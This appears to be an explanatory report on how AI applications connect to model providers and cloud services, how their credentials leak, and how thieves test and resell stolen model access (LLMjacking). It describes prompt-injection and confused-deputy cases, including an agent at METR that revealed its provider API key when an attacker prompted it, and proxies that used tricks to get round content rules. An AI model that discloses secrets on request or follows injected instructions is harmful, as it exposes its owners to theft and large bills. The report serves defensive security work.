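# Security of the API connections between AI services and cloud platforms

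## How AI applications connect to model providers and cloud services

An application programming interface (API) is a set of requests that one program accepts from another, usually over a network. Applications built on large language models tend to depend on APIs to reach both the model and their data. The application sends text to a model provider, a company or cloud service that runs AI models and sells access over an API, and gets text back. The application's data (customer records, files, mailboxes) is often stored on a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud, which has its own APIs.

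A service on the open internet has to identify the sender of each request so that it can reject unauthorised requests and bill the right customer. Each request therefore carries a credential. The simplest kind is the API key, a secret string that lets anyone who holds it use a service and bill its owner. Anthropic's *Authentication*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, describes API keys as static secrets that a customer generates once and sends with every request. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes much the same arrangement, with usage counted towards the customer's organisation and project.

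An API key is a bearer credential, which works for whoever presents it, without proof that the presenter is its owner. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the web standard for bearer tokens, under which possessing a token is enough to use it. A copied key works as well as the original, which the owner still has.

A simple chatbot needs a credential for its model provider and little else. An agent, a program in which a model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, also needs credentials for the systems it works on, such as a mailbox, database or payment system. How the agent uses those credentials depends on text the model generates.

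### One request through a refund assistant

A hypothetical online shop has a refund assistant, an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders in a cloud database and sends replies. The application is an ordinary program that the shop's developers wrote and run on a virtual machine at AWS. A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

The application fetches the email through a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent and calls other services on the agent's behalf. The shop runs two tool servers, one for email and one for orders. The email server opens the shop's Gmail mailbox with an OAuth token, a credential that gives an application limited access to a user's account without the user's password. Google issued the token after someone at the shop signed in and approved the access. Gmail access tokens expire after one hour,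 according to EmailEngine, a product that connects applications to mailboxes. The application can also hold a long-lived refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens.

What an OAuth token can do depends on its scope, the set of operations and resources that the application requested. In Google's example, a token for Google Calendar does not give access to Google Contacts. For email, Nango, a company that sells ready-made API integrations, lists one scope for viewing messages and settings, another for sending, and a broader one for reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all mail. The refund assistant only needs to read and send, but a developer in a hurry might request the broad scope because it covers both.

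Next the application combines the shop's standing instructions, the text of the email and a list of the available tools into a request for the model. It sends the request to an AI gateway, a server between applications and several model providers that holds the providers' keys and routes requests. The application holds only a key that the gateway issued. OpenRouter, a commercial gateway, issues such keys and lets customers set credit limits on them. The gateway checks the application's key, attaches the API key for the chosen model provider and forwards the request.

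Applications can authenticate with an API key or, where a cloud platform sells the model, with a cloud identity. AWS also lets a program use its cloud identity to generate a short-term API key for Anthropic's Claude models. The key lasts 12 hours by default.

The model provider runs the model and returns its output, which at this stage is not yet a reply to the customer. It is a tool call, a structured request, written by a model, that software around the model executes against an API:

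```json
{
  "name": "lookup_order",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "48213" }
}
```

These lines are only text. The model has no connection to the database and holds no password for it. The text has no effect until the application reads it, recognises the name of a tool and sends the call to the order tool server. Model Context Protocol (2025), a version of the standard that many agents use for tool calls, describes the same sequence: the model selects a tool, the client software sends the call, the tool server returns a result, and the client passes that result to the model. Permissions therefore attach to the software that executes the call, which receives the call without the reason for it.

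The connection between the application and the tool server may use another bearer token or no credential at all. Many implementations omit authentication, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guidance paper from the US National Security Agency.

The order tool server then queries the database through the cloud platform's API, using temporary credentials for a cloud role. A cloud role is an identity in a cloud account that has a list of permissions and that a program can take on. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, these credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects them. When a program asks directly to take on a role, the credentials last one hour by default, and the minimum setting is fifteen minutes.

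The database returns the order record for one kettle, which was paid for and delivered on Tuesday. The application adds this record to the conversation and sends a second request through the gateway. This time the model writes a call to a reply tool, with the text of the reply as its argument. The email tool server then sends the message under the same OAuth authorisation it used to fetch the complaint. Answering the customer with this one email takes two requests to the model and the following credentials.

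| Step | Credential | Issuer | Lifetime | What its holder can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application to AI gateway | API key for the gateway | Gateway operator | Depends on the gateway; often until someone revokes it | Run the models the gateway offers, up to any credit limit |
| AI gateway to model provider | API key for the provider | Model provider | Anthropic: from 3 hours to no expiry, fixed at creation | Run models and bill the key's owner |
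| Model output to application | None | None | None | Nothing, until software acts on the text |
| Application to tool server | Bearer token, or none | An authorisation server that the tool server accepts | NSA: the protocol sets no rule | Call the tools on offer |
| Order tool server to cloud API | Temporary credentials for a cloud role | Cloud platform | AWS: minutes to hours, then renewal | Everything on the role's list of permissions |
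| Email tool server to Gmail | OAuth token | Google, after a user consents | EmailEngine: 1 hour, with a long-lived refresh token | Read and send the shop's email, or more if the scope is broad |

An OAuth access token that expires after an hour offers little protection if the refresh token is stored in the same file. How long an API key lasts can also depend on whom it acts for. Anthropic ties a personal key to its user, so the key stops working when that person leaves the organisation, whereas an older type of key belongs to a workspace and keeps working after its creator leaves. Short-lived credentials can still grant broad access. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* replaces static keys with access tokens that last one hour by default, but these tokens carry the same access as a workspace API key unless an administrator chooses otherwise.

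### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The refund assistant's developers could have written their own code to connect it to each tool, but many developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Monthly downloads of MCP development kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, four times the level at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

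MCP standardizes the format of the messages. A client, the part of the application that implements the protocol, requests a list of tools from a tool server. For each tool, the server returns a name, usually a plain-language description, and a schema of the arguments it takes and their types. The client gives this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call in a standard message. In the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026), each request is independent and needs no session. Requests sent over the web include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or refuse the call without reading the message body.

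Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. A tool server that runs on the same machine as the application is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings passed to it at start-up. The specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but an implementer can leave this out and still comply. The July 2026 release tightened the handling of OAuth, for instance by binding a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them, but a developer can still put a tool server online with no authentication.

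### The metadata service

The order tool server needs a way to obtain temporary credentials without storing a permanent password on the machine, which would bring back the risk that temporary credentials are meant to avoid. Cloud platforms provide a metadata service for this, an internal address from which a program running in a cloud can request temporary credentials for its role. According to AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, "only software running on the instance can access it", where an instance is one virtual machine. The credentials come with an expiry date, and AWS makes new ones available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

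This improves on stored passwords, but it treats every program on the machine as entitled to the credentials. AWS states that they are available to every application on the instance, so the order tool server shares its role with any other program the shop installs there. An outsider may also obtain the credentials if a program on the machine fetches web addresses on request, because the outsider can ask it to fetch the internal address that supplies them. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* warns customers about it and names web proxies among the services that could expose credentials.

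### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in data the model reads, such as a web page, a document or, for the refund assistant, a customer's email. The attack can work because the shop's instructions and the customer's complaint reach the model as one run of text, with no hard boundary between instructions and data. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure to separate the two "instruction boundary collapse". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the hypothetical case of a phishing email whose text causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

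A confused deputy is a program with legitimate permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The idea is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare gave its compiler, a program that translates code, a licence to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler's licence covered that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing data was lost.

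Every line of the compiler's code was correct when written. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one to use for a given file. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises access to it. Users could then pass the compiler only files they already had the right to write.

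The refund assistant is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler. It acts for a customer who may see only one order, but its cloud role can read all of them. If an email leads the model to write a call for someone else's order, the tool server sends a query with valid credentials and the database returns the order. The assistant's case is arguably worse, because the Tymshare user could influence only one file name, in a field meant for file names, while someone who emails the assistant can send free text to the model that chooses the next action.

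### What makes a connection fragile

Bearer credentials are the first weakness, and common practice makes it worse. The Australian Signals Directorate warns about agents' keys that are static, shared among several agents or poorly protected. OpenAI can revoke a key within a few seconds, but only after someone notices that a copy is in use.

Broad default permissions increase the damage that misuse can cause. According to OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions*, a new user-owned key has full permissions unless someone restricts it, although the same screen offers restricted and read-only settings. The usual advice is to follow least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its task needs, but developers often grant access before they know what the task will need and seldom reduce it later. The Australian Signals Directorate's examples of excessive access include a calendar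 bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

Components may also accept each other's output without checking it, and the NSA lists this implicit trust among the risks of MCP systems. At the invented shop, the order tool server relies on the application to vet the call, the application relies on the model's call to reflect what the customer asked, and no component compares the order number with the sender's address. Such gaps are more likely when more parties are involved, and Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application.

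Even where a check exists, it may fail open, meaning that an error lets requests through. Suppose a shop adds a service that confirms whether an order belongs to the person asking about it, and that service stops responding. If the application looks up the order anyway, the check has failed open, and an attacker who can cause the error can bypass it. If the application refuses the lookup, the check has failed closed, and some honest customers have to wait for an answer. Developers have a reason to prefer failing open, since customers complain about delays but rarely about a missing check.

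AWS's *IMDS credential provider* describes a milder form of this problem. AWS's development kits use a newer version of the metadata service that requires a session token, but on certain errors they fall back to the older version, which does not. The fallback doesn't give an attacker access by itself, and it works only where the older version is still enabled, but it means the kits respond to an error by continuing with less protection. Old approvals cause a similar problem without any error. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

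### Taking the credential, or steering the program that holds it

Attackers abuse these connections either by stealing the credential or by manipulating the program that holds it. The method determines what the attacker gains, what the victim can see and which defences help.

A thief who copies the shop's API key for the model provider can use it from anywhere without involving the refund assistant, which may keep answering emails as usual. The thief can run models at the shop's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking, but cannot use the key to access the order database. The key stops working once the shop revokes it or it expires.

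An attacker who steers the refund assistant by email doesn't need a key, because the assistant sends the requests with its own credentials, from its usual machine and under its usual role. Expiring credentials don't stop the attack, since the program renews them itself. The attack is also harder to detect. In a procurement scenario that the Australian Signals Directorate constructed, the audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's identity. The program's permissions and any checks between the model's text and the API limit what the attacker can do.

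The metadata service is one point that the routes share. An attacker who tricks a program into requesting the service's internal address and passing on the response obtains a credential that works elsewhere until it expires.

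## How credentials for hosted models leak

To let an application call a hosted model, a developer has to put the API key somewhere the application can read it, usually the source code, a configuration file or a server's settings. People also paste keys into chats when something isn't working.

### Keys committed to code repositories

Code repositories store every earlier version of each file. If a developer writes an API key into a script for a quick test and commits the script (saves it to the repository), the key stays in that version even if the developer deletes it from the script the next day. If the repository is public, anyone can read the old version.

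GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys, scans new public commits on GitHub, the largest code host. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Leaked secrets for all services rose 34% to 28.65 million. About 113,000 of the AI secrets were keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model provider. GitHub blocks many commits that contain a key it recognises, but protection for a new provider's keys tends to come late. Keys for the gateway OpenRouter topped GitGuardian's list of the fastest-growing leaks.

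GitGuardian finds most of these secrets by their format, since many services issue keys with a fixed prefix or structure. It counts a match directly if the format is distinctive, but if a detector often produces false alarms, it counts a secret only if the first occurrence was valid. A machine-learning classifier handles passwords and other strings without a standard format, and another model removes strings that only look like secrets. GitGuardian also excludes repositories with abnormal leak rates, and it reran the improved filter on its data back to 2021 to make the years comparable.

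The 81% growth is less certain than the count itself. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and a new detector can make an old kind of leak look like a new one. GitGuardian revises past figures when its methods change materially, which should remove some of this effect. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, raise another problem with GitGuardian's counts, which is that detecting a credential does not establish that it worked or that anyone abused it. (Their employer sells a product that stores keys for agents.)

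GitGuardian did test whether secrets worked in several smaller samples, which cover credentials of every kind.

| Where the secrets were | Secrets found | Working when tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP configuration files on public GitHub | 24,008 | 2,117 (8.8%) |
| Machines infected by the Shai-Hulud 2 malware | 33,185 | At least 3,760 (11%) |
| Self-hosted GitLab code servers open to the internet | 57,000 | 12% |
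| Docker registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet | 23,000 | 15% |

If AI keys worked at similar rates, the 2025 total would include 100,000 to 200,000 usable ones. This is a rough guess because the rates vary widely by credential type and GitGuardian cannot test many of the secrets it finds.

MCP configuration files are a new source of leaks. Setup guides for popular tool servers often tell users to put an API key directly in the file, and some users then commit it with the rest of their project. Keys also leak from developers' machines. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malware hidden in JavaScript packages ran during installation and collected secrets from the machine. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who removes a key from one file has probably missed several others. These places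 included shell settings, build outputs and the caches of coding tools.

AI coding assistants may have made leaks more common for a while. In 2025, 3.2% of the public commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. Claude Code's commits were roughly twice as long for much of the year, which left more room for a key, so the comparison doesn't isolate the assistant's effect.

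Leaked secrets often keep working for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% were still valid. Teams copy a credential into build systems, packaged software and other repositories, then hesitate to revoke it because they don't know what will stop working. Few of the secrets from 2022 would have been for AI services, but the same problem applies to AI keys.

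### Keys on web servers

The usual alternative to writing a key into code is an environment variable, one of the program's start-up settings. Developers often keep these settings in a file on the server. Using an environment variable keeps the key out of the repository, but the application still needs to read it, so an attacker who can run code inside the application can read it too.

A flaw known as React2Shell let attackers run their own code on the servers of many websites. It affects server software from React, a widely used toolkit for building web pages, and many sites built with the Next.js framework include that software. An attacker can exploit an unpatched server with a single request, without logging in. The US government added React2Shell to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in December 2025.

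Attackers have used the flaw to collect credentials in several campaigns. In April, The DFIR Report (2026) described an attackers' server whose logs indicated more than 900 confirmed compromises. The stolen data included environment files and credentials for AI providers. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, counted at least 766 compromised hosts in a separate operation.

The largest of these campaigns was React2Keys. In *React2Keys* (30 November 2026), the security firm CloudSEK reports that the attacker stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims and compromised infrastructure associated with more than 400 organisations. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) dates the main run to 9–19 November, citing the news site BleepingComputer.

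The attacker found new targets through certificate transparency logs. A website needs a certificate to offer encrypted connections, and the companies that issue certificates record each one in public logs, along with the site's address, so that owners can notice if someone else obtains a certificate for their site. The attacker's software checked six of these logs every three minutes, tested the new addresses for signs of Next.js, and tried the exploit on the sites that matched. In this campaign, the first probe could reach a new server within minutes, while its developer may still have assumed that nobody knew about it.

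On each compromised server, the software searched the environment variables for anything that looked like a credential. It also read environment files, cloud credential files and the SSH keys that administrators use to log in to other machines. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes further stages that requested temporary AWS credentials from the metadata service, took the equivalent tokens on Microsoft Azure, connected to the victims' databases and copied their code repositories with the full history. One server held a credential for a secrets manager, which stores an organisation's keys centrally, and the attacker used it to copy everything inside. The attacker also took login tokens for Claude Code and tested stolen AI keys at about ten model providers.

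All of these numbers come from CloudSEK, which sells threat monitoring and launched a tool for checking exposure to the campaign. The press coverage repeats its figures without adding an independent count. However, CloudSEK worked from the attacker's own records, including a 1.9-million-line log, and these are better evidence than an outside estimate. The 19,000 "victims" are probably individual servers, since ThreatRoundup calls them hosts and the number of organisations is much smaller.

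Installing the React patch stops the exploit but does not disable keys the attacker has already copied. The attacker also added an SSH key to compromised servers, which allows them to log in again after the patch. CloudSEK therefore advises owners of exposed servers to replace every secret those servers could read and to check which SSH keys the servers accept.

Keys can also leak from a platform that hosts customers' applications. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed unauthorised access to the secrets customers had stored there for their applications, and told affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure does not show that the intruders took or used every secret.

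### Keys pasted into prompts and kept in logs

People often paste credentials into messages to get help quickly. GitGuardian found that 28% of leak incidents inside organisations in 2025 began entirely outside code, in tools such as the chat service Slack and the issue tracker Jira. Pasting a key into a conversation with a model is similar, but the software around the model can make more copies of the key.

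If a developer at the refund shop can't get the order lookup to work and pastes the failing code, with the key in it, into a coding assistant, the assistant's software sends the key to the model provider and saves it in the conversation history. According to Kenney and colleagues, further copies can appear in execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and the code that the model writes in reply. If the developer commits that code, the key is in the repository as well. Revoking the key makes all these copies useless, but deleting the original message does not.

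*WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of users' conversations with chat models about code, gives some evidence that people include credentials in their prompts. A search for strings that resembled credentials flagged 1,380 conversations, but many contained only placeholders, such as an instruction to insert a key. After automatic filtering, the researchers inspected 209 conversations by hand and found actual secrets in 111. Users had supplied the secrets in 84 of these, which contained only 34 distinct keys because some people sent the same prompt repeatedly. Some of the keys still worked, so the researchers withheld their list.

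A credential can also reach the model without anyone typing it into a chat. Many agents load skills, which are packages of instructions and code for a particular task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that an author may write a credential into the skill's plain-language instructions, which the model reads. A skill's code may also print a credential, and the agent's software then passes the output to the model. Existing scanners tend to miss both cases because they look for secrets in source code.

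### Keys an agent reveals when asked

If an agent can read a key, an attacker may be able to get it by asking the agent. This happened in March 2026 in an attack on METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026).

A METR researcher was running agents on a personal AWS virtual machine through a web dashboard. The researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data, but the machine held an API key for the account METR uses to run publicly available models. The researcher had deliberately put the dashboard on the internet, behind a Google login. The dashboard was "vibe-coded" (written by an AI model from the researcher's descriptions), and a fault silently disabled its login check. The check failed open, so for several days anyone who found the dashboard could use it.

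METR suspects that the attacker searched newly registered websites, for example in certificate transparency lists, for names that suggested language models or agents. Because the login was disabled, the attacker could open the dashboard and prompt an agent directly, without hiding instructions in a document as in an indirect prompt injection. The attacker told the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and it did. The attacker then added an SSH key to the machine to keep access.

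Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to run public models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but METR did not have to pay because the model developer had given it free credits.

METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner. Its staff regularly run large evaluations and were used to seeing odd errors about usage limits, many of which did not reflect high usage. Its internal usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. And because METR was not paying, its spending had no natural ceiling, and it could not set a limit on this type of key at the time. The free credits saved METR from a large bill, but they also meant that it received no bill that would have alerted it.

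Once METR realised the extra usage was not part of an evaluation, it traced the activity to the researcher's machine. It revoked the researcher's access, shut the machine down, replaced the credentials stored there and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the AI company whose models the attacker had used. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines, introduced a security review for applications that researchers want to put online, and added spending alerts to keys where it can.

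The login was off for several days, but the attacker used the key for three weeks. Restoring the login would have kept out new visitors, but someone who already had the key could still have used it.

Attackers targeted METR again in early May, probing its public systems using AI agents, trying stolen passwords and attempting to phish staff. A tip-off suggested that they wanted money and perhaps access to frontier models. METR found no sign that they obtained any non-public data.

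Agents may also publish keys without an attacker asking for them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) scanned posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings matching the patterns of API keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. The placeholders in the WildCode conversations suggest that some of these matches are not real keys.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

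In all of these cases, someone exposed a key that had been secret from the start. Google, by contrast, told developers for more than a decade that certain API keys were safe to publish. A website that displayed a Google map, for instance, included a key in the page's code, where any visitor could read it. Google intended the key to identify which project to bill, not to protect private data.

The risk changed when Google began to accept the same type of key for Gemini, its family of AI models. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, a report that the company Truffle Security published in February 2026, explains how a harmless key could become a sensitive one:

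1. A developer creates a key for Google Maps and puts it on a public web page, as Google's instructions say.
2. Months or years later, a colleague enables the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project, perhaps to build a prototype.
3. The old key can now use Gemini as well, unless someone has restricted it. Google sends no warning to the developer who published it.

New keys were also unrestricted by default, so a key created just for a map worked with every API enabled in the project. Anyone who copied such a key from the page could run Gemini at the owner's expense and use up the owner's quota. They could also read files and other content that the owner had stored through the Gemini API.

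Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with access to Gemini. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google. One key had been on the public website of a Google product since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers successfully used it to request a list of available models. The web as a whole probably contains more working keys, since Common Crawl archives only part of it.

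Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. It then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Google had still not finished fixing the underlying problem in February, when the 90-day disclosure period ended and Truffle Security published its findings.

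Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) includes several victims' accounts of what stolen keys cost them. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key, another reported a bill for $1 million, and a small business owner in Canada reported one for $10,000. Truffle Security links these bills to keys that attackers copied from public pages, but the victims' reports don't establish how each key leaked.

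A developer checking a website for secrets in 2022 would have been right to leave a Maps key in place. By 2025, the same key on the same unchanged page could give strangers access to private files. A record of which keys are public is therefore useful only if someone also checks periodically what those keys can do.

Google's eventual fix separates the two uses. Since 19 June 2026, the Gemini API has rejected unrestricted standard keys. Google planned to stop accepting all standard keys for Gemini by September and to require a new type that works only with the Gemini API by default. Until then, a standard key would still work if its owner had explicitly allowed it to use Gemini, even if the key was also on a public web page.

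## What thieves do with stolen model access

Thieves tend to test credentials before they use or sell them, because someone who has collected thousands from web servers and code repositories doesn't know which ones are worth anything. The owner may already have revoked a key, or the account behind it may not have access to the models that buyers want.

### Testing a credential

*Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes two scripts that the monitoring company Datadog found on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. Both scripts check which AWS credentials in a list can run models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models. Datadog read the code but did not watch anyone use it, so this is evidence about thieves' tools and not about a particular attack.

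The more elaborate script first looks up which AWS account and identity a credential belongs to. It then requests a list of Bedrock models in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). Next it sends a model the word "ping" and limits the reply to four tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text. Any reply counts as a success. The script uses small, cheap models by default, and the short reply keeps the cost of testing close to zero.

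The script also has a mode for Anthropic's Claude models, which AWS customers can run only after submitting a form about their intended use. If AWS returns an error saying the form is missing, the script stops trying Claude in that region. Another option looks up the account's promotional credits, which helps the thief estimate what the credential is worth.

These steps leave traces in CloudTrail, AWS's log of the API requests made in an account.

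| Step | What the thief learns | What the owner may see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the account | Whether the credential works, and whose it is | An identity request, which ordinary software also makes |
| List the models | Which models each region offers | List requests, often for several regions in a row |
| Send a tiny prompt | Whether the account can run a given model | The model's name, the sender's address and any error, but not the prompt |
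| Look up credits | How much free usage the account has | A billing query, which an application that only runs models has little reason to make |

Legitimate developers make most of these requests too, so their order and timing are better evidence of theft than any single log entry. A detection rule in Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when someone uses the same long-term key to list the available models and then run one within 15 minutes. A thief who runs a model without listing them first would not trigger the alert.

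CloudTrail doesn't store prompts or replies. An AWS customer who wants them has to turn on a separate log. In 2024, Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw attackers check whether this log was on. The proxy software they appeared to be using rejects any AWS key with prompt logging enabled, which its developers describe as a privacy measure. The same attackers also tested access without running a model. They sent a request with an impossible reply length and could tell from the type of error whether the credential had permission.

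### How soon the test comes

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026), a small study from September 2026, measured the gap between the theft of credentials and their testing. It used honeypots, which are fake systems set up for attackers to find. These servers offered files containing decoy AWS credentials. Each decoy could identify itself, but its permissions denied everything else, and any attempt to use it alerted the researchers.

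Over six days, six machines rented from Google Cloud collected the decoy credentials (53 according to the post's summary, 52 according to its main text). The software on these machines posed as the web crawlers of AI companies, including xAI's GrokBot, and searched for files where coding assistants and AI development tools store their keys. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials and began trying them on Bedrock within ten seconds. It sent 19 requests to Amazon's cheapest text model, and AWS refused them all.

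The researchers issued the credentials themselves, so they knew exactly when each theft happened. The study shows that at least one operator had fully automated the step from stealing a credential to testing it, but it can't show how common this is. According to the post's summary, the attempts came within ten seconds of each theft, but the text documents that gap only twice, on 29 August and 3 September. hrbrmstr could not tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several people sharing tools. Because the decoys denied every model request, nobody knows what the operator would have done with a working credential.

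A second operator in the same study used stolen decoys to look up sending limits for email and text messages, and never tried to use a model. An AWS credential is valuable for several kinds of crime besides gaining model access. Entro, a company that sells security for machine credentials, ran a similar experiment by leaking AWS keys on public platforms. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* also describes bots that checked permissions, listed models and then tried to run them.

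The best evidence of what happens after a successful test is a real attack from October 2026. At least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents that month. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) followed two companies' AWS keys that thieves had obtained through one of these breaches. Read and McCarthy both work for Wiz, another cloud security company.

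Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone sent a single model request with each key, as part of a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. The requests came from a home internet address. Requests for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, and then requests for Claude Opus 5.5 worked. For the next few days, each key received 14 to 120 unauthorised requests a day. The requests on the two keys arrived about a minute apart, which suggests that one program was checking that both still worked. The companies' own software used these keys heavily, so the extra requests would have been easy to miss.

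On the fourth day, the thief tried one of the keys on models from many different developers. A few hours later, a script looked up the account's usage limits, and bulk traffic began 22 seconds later. The thief sent roughly 800,000 requests over about 30 hours, or seven a second, until someone dealt with the key. About 90% of them succeeded, and three quarters of the successful ones went to Claude Opus models. The key's permissions allowed the thief to spread requests across AWS regions worldwide, so AWS rejected only about 6% for exceeding a rate limit.

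The quiet days give defenders time to act. In this case, the owner had four days to notice a new address and a failed request for a model in the log, and to revoke the key at almost no cost.

### From a worst-case estimate to real bills

Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking in May 2024, in the first report on the practice. The report described real attackers using an account in which Sysdig had turned on full logging. They had stolen cloud credentials from a server with an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. Their script could check credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock, OpenAI, Anthropic and the gateway OpenRouter.

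The report became known for its estimate that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Sysdig did not take this number from a bill. It multiplied the most text that an account could process by the price of Claude 2, one of the models available at the time:

1. AWS's initial quota allowed 500,000 tokens a minute in each region.
2. A thousand tokens cost $0.008 as input and $0.024 as output, an average of $0.016. At the full quota this comes to $8 a minute.
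3. A day has 1,440 minutes, so one region costs $11,520 a day.
4. Four regions cost $46,080 a day.

The arithmetic is right, but the figure holds only if the attacker uses the whole quota in four regions for 24 hours and half of the tokens are output. It would be lower for the many applications that send much more text than they get back, and higher with a larger quota or a more expensive model. BeyondTrust's *bedrock keys security* repeats the calculation with the May 2026 list price of Claude Opus 4.7 and gets about $18,000 a day for each region, also as a worst case.

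Measured charges have since risen. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) is based on attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated for its clients. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some of these cases exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and that they reached $1 million in total at some organisations before they cut off access. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that one attacker made more than 500,000 model requests in under eight hours.

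| Amount | Source | What it is based on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $46,080 a day | Sysdig | Estimate from quota and price, four regions, 2024 |
| About $18,000 a day per region | BeyondTrust | Estimate from quota and price, 2026 |
| More than $100,000 in one day | Muncaster, on Mandiant's cases | Fraudulent charges in real incidents |
| Up to $1 million in total | Muncaster, on Mandiant's cases | Fraudulent charges in real incidents |
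| Hundreds to thousands of dollars | Read and McCarthy | Users' social media posts after one of the October breaches |

The Mandiant figures are the best available evidence of serious losses, but they describe the worst cases. A company that hires incident responders has usually suffered more than one that notices a few odd requests and replaces a key. The figures are also amounts charged, which victims may not have to pay in full. METR, for instance, had free credits and paid nothing. None of these sources gives a typical loss, so it would be a mistake to quote $46,000 or $1 million as one.

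A company can be a target even if it has no AI application and no API key for a model provider. In several of Mandiant's cases, the attacker used stolen credentials to enter a company's cloud account and switched on model services that the company had not activated. One attacker created short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud, deleted them after use, and watched the victim's billing page to track the charges.

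### The resale market

A thief could sell stolen keys directly, but many sellers keep them and sell access through a reverse proxy, in effect an AI gateway that runs on those keys. A buyer who had the keys might copy them, resell them or use them so carelessly that the owner notices. Proxy customers never see a key, and if a key stops working, the proxy can switch to another.

Sysdig saw signs of this arrangement in 2024, when requests in its case were labelled as coming from an open-source program called OAI Reverse Proxy. Another security company, Permiso, recorded the prompts and replies from a hijacked Bedrock account, which it discusses in *When AI Gets Hijacked*. The attacker was using the account to run a sexual role-play chat service, with well-known tricks to get round the model's content rules. The service's users may not have known where its models came from.

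The same proxy program appears in Microsoft's legal action against a network it calls Storm-2139. In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content, and found that the keys had come from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), from February, names four of the defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam.

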